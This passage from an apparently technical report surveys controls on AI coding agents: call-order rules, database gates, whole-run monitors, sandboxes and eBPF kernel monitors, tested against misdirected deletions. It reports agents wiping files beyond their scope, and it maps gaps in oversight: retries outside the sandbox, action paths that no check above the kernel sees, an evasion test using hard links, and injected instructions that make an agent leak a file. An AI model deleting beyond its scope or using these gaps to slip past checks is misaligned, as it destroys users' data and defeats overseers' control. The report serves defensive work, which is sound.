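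On 128 artificial cases, adding the risk score raised the share of correct responses from 37% to 64%, but the rules alone detected unsafe plans just as well. Some of the remaining errors would only mean asking the user about a plan that the system should have returned for revision. The system keeps earlier tool outputs as context, but it checks a plan before the planned calls run, so it can't use their output.

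### Rules that use earlier output or the current state

Some actions are wrong only because of what happened before them. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, which enforces rules about the order of tool calls. It records every call with its arguments, its output and relevant facts from the tool's database.

In one example, a shop's agent may open an order only after successfully looking up the customer by email, and the lookup's output must match the customer who placed the order. As the model writes its next call, Agent-C translates the rule into a logical formula and uses a solver to test whether the call would break the rule. If it would, the model has to generate a different call.

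The researchers tested Agent-C on customer service tasks for a shop and an airline. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules in 77.4% of cases without Agent-C and 100% with it. The share of tasks completed within the rules rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. Agents based on open-weight models followed the rules 38% of the time on their own, 82% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C.

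A score of 100% means that no call broke a written rule, but the rules may not have covered every harmful action. The tools also had named arguments, such as an order number, which are much easier to check than a line of shell code.

The same idea could still help with deletions. Before the agent deletes a folder, a harness could require it to print the folder's full path in the same shell, and then compare that output with the scope. If `SCRATCH` were empty, the printed path would show the error before anything was deleted.

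Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested a simpler design that puts four small programs, called gates, in front of an airline agent's tools. Before a call changes a booking, a gate reads the database and checks the change against one written rule. For example, one gate blocks the agent from cancelling a reservation that doesn't qualify. The gates use no language model. If a gate blocks a call, the agent gets the reason and can try something else.

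The gates raised GPT-4o mini's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 trials. A repeat with 750 new trials gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. Nearly all of the gain came from the cancellation gate, which was right all 161 times it refused a call. Another gate was right only 5% of the time, so developers should measure each rule separately. GPT-5.2 also improved, from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers didn't repeat that test.

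Refusing actions helped here because a forbidden change would have ruined the task, although refusals usually make an agent less useful. Most of the gain came from tasks where a gate refused something. The researchers found little benefit where the tools already rejected forbidden changes.

The airline results also show a weakness of output monitoring. In 78% of the observed failures, the database ended up wrong although no tool had returned an error. The output looked like that of a correct cancellation, so an output monitor would have had nothing to detect. A gate that reads the current state can catch such a mistake before it happens. For shell commands, an equivalent check would look up the variable's value and the folder's real location just before the command starts.

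These systems differ in how much tool output they use:

| System | What it judges | Tool output it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, auto mode | Each call | None, apart from notes attached by a hook |
| *AgentSpec* | Each action or change of state | Earlier steps are available, but the three default rules check the current call |
| Yuan and colleagues | Each call | None |
| Hossain and colleagues | A plan of several calls | Earlier output, as context |
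| Reddy and colleagues | Each change to a record | None, because the gates read the database |
| Kamath and colleagues | Each call and the calls before it | Output of finished calls |

None of them reads the output of a command that is still running.

### Monitors of the whole run

An output line such as `removed '/srv/reports/2024.csv'` doesn't show whether the user asked for that deletion. A monitor that reads the whole run can look for the request, an approval, or the earlier step that supplied the path.

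Kekatos and colleagues express such conditions in a formal logic. Their rule for destructive actions is

□ ∀a. (destructive(a) → ◆ approved(a))

The symbol □ means "at every point in the run", ∀a means "for every action a", and ◆ means "at some earlier point". The formula requires an earlier approval for every destructive action. The logic can also set a time limit, such as requiring consent within the past 24 hours.

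The researchers replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks through an existing program for checking such formulas. AgentDojo contains runs with text planted to misdirect the agent, and STAC contains 483 attacks built from calls that look harmless individually. The five general rules detected 71.8% of the STAC attacks, but they fired too often on harmless AgentDojo runs to be usable for blocking.

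The timing matters as much as the detection rate:

| When a rule first fired | AgentDojo | STAC |
|---|---|---|
| Before the final harmful call | 52.4% | 11.8% |
| At that call | 17.7% | 61.5% |
| Never | 29.9% | 26.7% |

When a warning came early in AgentDojo, it typically came one call before the harmful one. A supervisor could then refuse the next call or apply a stricter halting rule to the next command. In STAC, the warning usually came only with the harmful call itself, so the supervisor would have to check the rule before running that call.

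These results probably understate what the logic can do, because neither benchmark records times and the AgentDojo runs record no approvals. Without approvals, the rules did no better on AgentDojo than a list of keywords would have. The researchers found that the rules separated harmful from harmless runs better when the record included details such as where a payee's name came from. A harness that uses such rules should record approvals and the object each one covers, so that approval to delete one temporary folder does not count as approval to delete a drive.

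Both benchmarks consist of deliberate attacks, so the percentages may not apply to an agent that misquotes a path. The study also replayed finished runs, so it couldn't measure how an agent would respond to a refusal.

A monitor that treats each tool call as one event also receives nothing while the call is running. Such a monitor could have judged the July Cursor deletion, a single call that lasted 40.8 seconds, only before the call started or after it ended.

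Judging more context with a language model also takes more time and money. Each request to Claude Code's classifier includes part of the session's record and delays the action by a round trip. When a subagent finishes, the classifier reviews its work as a whole. If the classifier finds a problem, it adds a warning to the subagent's report, but the actions have already taken effect.

Partnership on AI argues that developers should base the amount of monitoring on how serious a failure would be, whether someone could undo it, and how much freedom the agent has. It warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and that a badly tuned monitor can overwhelm people with alerts or miss critical failures. On this reasoning, an agent that edits files under version control needs little more than cheap rules, while access to a production database justifies a slower check before every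 deletion.

### Which check catches which failure first

The best division of labour depends on where the evidence of a mistake first appears:

| Failure | Where the evidence first appears | What can catch it first |
|---|---|---|
| `rm -rf ~/` in a cleanup command | Command text | A fixed rule |
| A wildcard after a variable that may be empty | Command text | A fixed rule that requires `:?` or a full path |
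| A variable that an earlier shell set but the current one lacks | The current shell | A check that looks up the value, or else the output monitor |
| A shell that misreads quotation marks | Sometimes the text, otherwise the output | A strict quoting rule, or else the output monitor |
| A script that computes the wrong path | Output, if the script prints any | The output monitor |
| A cancellation that the airline's rules forbid | Database | A gate |
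| A refund before the customer has proved who they are | Earlier calls | A rule about the order of calls |
| A security test that drifts to another company's systems | Several calls and their results | A monitor of the whole run |

A harness can run the fixed rules on every command because they take almost no time. It can use the classifier only for calls the rules don't settle, and start the output monitor with any command that might change files. The output monitor matters most for the empty variable, the misread quotation marks and the script, where a check before the command starts may not reveal the real target.

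A request that does all its damage at once, such as PocketOS's `volumeDelete`, needs a gate that looks up the target first.

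## Sandboxes and monitors in the operating system

Each time `rm` deletes a file, it must request the deletion from the operating system's kernel through a system call. A sandbox or kernel monitor acts on that call, so it works even when the command prints nothing.

### Claude Code's sandbox

Claude Code includes a sandbox that is off by default. Users turn it on with the command `/sandbox`. On macOS it uses Seatbelt, which is built into the operating system. On Linux, including Linux inside Windows, it uses bubblewrap, a separate program that the user may have to install.

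With the sandbox on, a shell command can write and delete only in the working directory, a temporary directory and any directories the user adds, but it can read almost the whole computer. It can reach the network only through a proxy, which checks each host against a list of allowed hosts that starts empty. The same limits apply to every process the command starts. The operating system enforces them while the command runs, so they hold even if a variable is empty or a quotation mark is misread.

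In this sandbox, the misdirected deletion of `/usr/bin` would fail on the first file and on every file after it. On Linux, the error would also change. Anthropic notes that when Git can't replace a file outside the writable directories, its error ends with "Read-only file system", and `rm` should give the same reason:

`rm: cannot remove '/usr/bin/awk': Read-only file system`

In the sandbox, `rm` also fails on the user's own files outside the permitted directories, and it prints a line for each one instead of deleting it silently. An output monitor can therefore detect an attempt to delete the home directory that it would otherwise have missed.

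The new wording also removes a source of false alarms, because "Read-only file system" appears only when a command tries to change something, while a harmless search can trigger "Permission denied" just by reading. A package manager that can't write to its cache may also print "Read-only file system", so the monitor should still check for a deletion message beside it.

The refusals can also make things worse, because Claude Code lets the model rerun a command outside the sandbox after it fails inside. The user or a classifier has to approve the retry, depending on the mode, except in the mode that skips prompts. A permission rule that allows a command also approves its retry. If a user has allowed `python *`, a cleanup script could fail safely in the sandbox and then run again with full access. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false prevents this. An output monitor that halts the agent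 after the first refusals would also prevent it, and would show the user which path the script was trying to delete.

### What the sandbox leaves out

The sandbox covers only shell commands. Claude Code's file tools, its hooks and any local MCP servers run outside it. Docker doesn't work inside the sandbox, so people who need Docker have to exclude its commands, which then run with the user's full access. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it unless the user has set `failIfUnavailable`.

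Inside the working directory, the sandbox protects a short list of files, such as Claude Code's settings and Git's hooks, but a command can delete everything else. So if someone starts a session in their home directory, the sandbox lets commands delete nearly all their personal files.

The temporary directory variable, `$TMPDIR`, normally refers to different directories inside and outside the sandbox, so a cleanup command that runs outside may use the wrong directory. Anthropic has removed the most dangerous case by having Claude Code supply a real directory when the user's shell leaves `$TMPDIR` empty.

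Claude Code has no sandbox on native Windows. Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, an earlier version of the guide, said support was planned, but the October 2026 version still tells Windows users to run Claude Code inside Linux. Even inside Linux, a sandboxed command may be able to start a Windows program outside the sandbox unless the user has installed an optional filter. The earlier version calls the sandbox's effect on speed minimal but gives no measurement.

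### Kernel monitors

Most kernel monitors for agents use eBPF, a Linux technology for running small programs inside the kernel when a chosen event occurs, such as a process starting or a file being deleted. Before loading a program, the kernel checks that it will finish and won't corrupt memory. An administrator can add or remove these programs without restarting the machine. Because the programs run in the kernel, they are harder for a compromised agent to tamper with (*Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*, 2026).

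An eBPF program can receive the path of every file that a runaway `rm` deletes, including those it deletes silently. If the program attaches at the start of the system call, it gets the path as `rm` passed it. If it attaches deeper in the kernel's file code, it gets the folder after the kernel has followed any links, which avoids most of the path problems that an output monitor has to solve.

Tetragon, an open-source security monitor, uses eBPF to record process starts, system calls, file access and network access. Tetragon's *Enforcement* describes two ways it can also intervene. It can make a call return an error, so the operation never happens, or send the process a signal such as SIGKILL, which ends the process but may not prevent the operation that triggered it.

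For deletions, killing the process is slightly worse than returning an error. In *Signaling from within*, Haesbaert sent SIGKILL from an eBPF program during various system calls on four Linux file systems. The process always died, but the file it was deleting disappeared every time. The kernel acts on a signal only when a system call is about to return to the program, and by then the deletion has taken place. Killing `rm` on its first out-of-scope deletion would therefore usually lose one file that returning an error would have saved. The same test showed that a kill doesn't prevent a process from emptying or renaming a file, and losing even one large file can be serious.

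*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that reads kernel events and the traffic between an agent and its model, then links the model's responses to what programs did shortly afterwards. In one test, planted instructions led an agent to send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight reduced the record from 521 events to 37, and a second language model recognised the attack. The tool only observes, so a supervisor would need another one to stop the agent.

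*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) can also stop operations, using rules that cover the agent and every process it starts. One rule blocks the deletion of anything under `/data/moltbot`. A rule can also depend on earlier events, for example by refusing a commit unless the tests have passed since the last edit.

In a test with 38 rules and 190 generated runs, ActPlane detected 77% of the violations, compared with 34–40% for three systems that check tool calls. Those systems missed almost every violation when the forbidden action was hidden inside another file. ActPlane also wrongly interfered with 18 of the 76 harmless runs, nearly always because a model had written the rule too broadly.

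A halt should come with an explanation. In the same test, agents corrected their behaviour after 98% of detected violations when ActPlane gave the reason, but after only 31% when they got an error with no explanation. A language model judged these outcomes, but the gap is large enough to be convincing.

Tether, the system-call monitor from Sistla and colleagues, keeps a command from doing damage before the monitor can detect it. It runs each command on a disposable layer over the file system, where changes don't touch the real files. A proxy holds network requests until the policy allows them. When the command finishes, Tether keeps the file changes only if the policy permits everything the command did.

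Tether currently uses an older tracing tool, `strace`, instead of eBPF. It can't follow the details of database operations or background processes, though a policy can block them. In a test against an agent trying to evade it, the attack success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions as the researchers fixed gaps, including one involving hard links.

| System | What it can stop | Measured slowdown |
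|---|---|---|
| AgentSight | Nothing | 2.9% on average, from 0.4% to 4.9% by task |
| Tetragon | One operation or the whole process | Not given |
| ActPlane | One operation or the whole process | 1.9% for an agent's tool calls and 6.5% for building the Linux kernel, with 32 rules |
| Tether | Every file change by a command | "Significant", with no figure |

ActPlane's slowdown stayed below 8.4% with 100 rules, although no rule fired during those measurements. A slowdown of a few per cent matters little for most coding work, especially since agents spend much of their time waiting for the model.

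Prempti, from the team behind Falco, applies Falco's rule language to tool calls before they run, according to CNCF. Falco can monitor system calls, but Prempti is not a kernel monitor. If an agent compiles a program and starts it, Prempti receives those two commands but no record of what the program does, so it belongs with the permission rules and hooks. Its advantage is that it needs no administrator rights and also works on macOS and Windows. By default, it asks the user about file access outside the project and blocks access to sensitive places such as `/etc/`.

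### How much each kind of control covers

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an agent can act and eight designs for controlling them. One has no controls. Three use a gateway, a server between the harness and its tools. The simplest gateway checks only tool calls sent over HTTP, the next also blocks other network traffic, and the strictest also checks calls to local tool servers. Three designs work inside the harness: its own permission rules, those rules plus a gateway, and a separate policy engine. The last works in the kernel.

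The table shows which paths each kind of control can check in principle. The gateway column is for the strictest gateway, and the three designs inside the harness have the same coverage. "Depends" means the result depends on the system's configuration.

| How the agent acts | Gateway | Inside the harness | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harness process changes a file or opens a connection itself | No | No | Yes |
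| A request goes through a local helper, such as a database socket | No | No | Yes |
| A scheduler or background service runs a job later | No | No | Depends |
| A process keeps running after its tool call returns | No | No | Yes |
| A tool server sends a request back to the harness | No | No | Yes |
| A tool works only in the harness's memory | No | Yes | No |
| The harness starts a program, such as a shell | No | Yes | Yes |
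| A program connects directly to the network | Blocked | No | Yes |
| The harness calls a tool server over HTTP | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The harness calls a tool server through standard input and output | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The harness calls a tool server through another local channel | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A tool calls a tool server itself | Depends | No | Yes |
| A subagent does the work | Depends | Depends | Yes |
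| The harness acts on the model's text without a tool call | Depends | No | Yes |
| The harness sends a tool server some other request | Depends | No | Yes |

The first five paths escape every control above the kernel, even when those controls are combined. The first path may be less of a problem than the table suggests. Toyoda and colleagues give Claude Code's file tools as an example of it, but Anthropic says those tools follow its permission rules, so the harness can check them.

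"Yes" means only that the control has a chance to check the action. A harness can check `rm -rf "$SCRATCH/usr/bin"` before it runs and still approve it.

To test their predictions, the researchers replayed 15 fixed actions under each design, without a language model. A separate eBPF sensor recorded what happened in the kernel. The researchers compared the sensor's record with the control's log and classified each action as checked, bypassed or prevented. Before each run, they confirmed that the control was working by sending it an action it had to refuse.

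The 15 actions covered only four of the 15 paths: the harness's own operations, direct network connections, tool calls over HTTP, and tool calls through standard input and output. The results matched the predictions for those four. The other 11 rows of the table, including the one for starting a shell command, are based only on analysis.

The kernel test also showed how far a real product can fall short of what its position allows. ActPlane checked seven of the 15 actions. It missed all seven tool calls, because it had no hooks for them, and a network message sent over UDP, which it doesn't cover. The harness's permission rules with a gateway checked only the seven tool calls. Together, the two would have checked 14 of the 15 actions, all but the UDP message, although nobody ran them together.

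### Where an output monitor fits

Toyoda and colleagues don't classify output monitors, so the monitors' place in this scheme is an inference. A monitor in a shell wrapper sits between the running command and the harness. It covers programs the harness starts if they print what they are doing, and processes that keep running if they still write to the same pipe. It can sometimes detect a direct network connection. It receives no output from the harness's own file operations or from jobs a scheduler runs later.

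An output monitor covers no path that a kernel monitor can't reach, but its evidence is easier to read. For example, "cannot remove" beside a path gives both the attempted action and its result in ordinary words. A kernel record has the path and the process, but not the tool call or session behind them, and it may be mixed with records from unrelated programs. However, the kernel record includes nearly every effect, while printed output omits whatever the command doesn't report.

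Both kinds of monitor must get the scope from another source. A kernel monitor can report exactly which file `rm` deleted, but not whether the user wanted it deleted. Zheng and colleagues studied the instruction files that 64 software projects give to agents. Of the 1,127 rules about things a computer can observe, only 26% named every command and path needed to enforce them. Most of the others required knowledge of the project, such as where it keeps its data, and some depended on the current task.

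An output monitor is also easier to install because it can run under an ordinary account on any operating system, whereas ActPlane needs a privileged process and a compatible Linux kernel. Toyoda and colleagues report that ActPlane's programs failed to load on two of the three kernels they mention trying.

### One deletion under each protection

Suppose the agent runs `rm -rf "$SCRATCH"/*` in `/home/ana/demo` to empty its `scratch` folder, but the variable is empty and no earlier check refuses the command. As before, `rm` works through the folders under the root directory in alphabetical order. It spends a tenth of a second printing errors for system files it can't delete before it reaches `/home`.

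Ana has 2,000 files in the project and 100,000 elsewhere in her home directory. `rm` deletes 5,000 files a second, close to the July Cursor rate, so deleting them all would take about 20 seconds. The kernel rules permit deletions only in `scratch`, and the output monitor halts the command within 10 milliseconds of the second refusal. These numbers are all assumptions.

The last column shows what would happen if the mistake had pointed `rm` straight at Ana's home directory, where her account can delete everything.

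| Protection | When it acts | Files lost, starting at the root | Files lost, home directory only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 102,000 | 102,000 |
| Output monitor | After the second refusal | 0 | 102,000 |
| Output monitor that waits 2.1 seconds for a language model | After the model's verdict | About 10,000 | 102,000 |
| Sandbox | At each attempt outside the project | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Sandbox and output monitor | At each attempt, then a halt after the second refusal | 0 | Up to 2,000 |
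| Kernel monitor that only observes | Never | 102,000 | 102,000 |
| Kernel rule that kills the process | At the first forbidden deletion | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| Kernel rule that returns an error | Before each forbidden deletion | 0 | 0 |
| Disposable file layer | After the command finishes | 0 | 0 |

With only the sandbox, `rm` deletes the whole project, because the sandbox allows deletions there and `rm` continues past the refusals elsewhere until it reaches `/home/ana/demo`. Adding the output monitor saves the project in the first case, because the refusals come before `rm` reaches it. In the second case, the result depends on whether `rm` reaches the project before the other folders.

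The kernel rules do better than the sandbox here mainly because their scope is narrower. If they permitted deletions anywhere in the project, a rule that returns an error would not prevent the loss of the same 2,000 files. The disposable layer also needs a policy that forbids the deletion, or it will save the damage as a normal result.

In the first case, no files are lost under the rule that kills the process if its hook runs before the kernel's ordinary permission check, because an attempt to delete a system file triggers the rule even though the kernel would have refused the deletion. If the hook runs after that check, refused attempts never reach it, and the first deletion it detects is of one of Ana's own files.

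The three Cursor deletions happened on native Windows, where Claude Code's sandbox doesn't run. All the tests of kernel tools described here used Linux, but an output monitor could have run on the users' machines.
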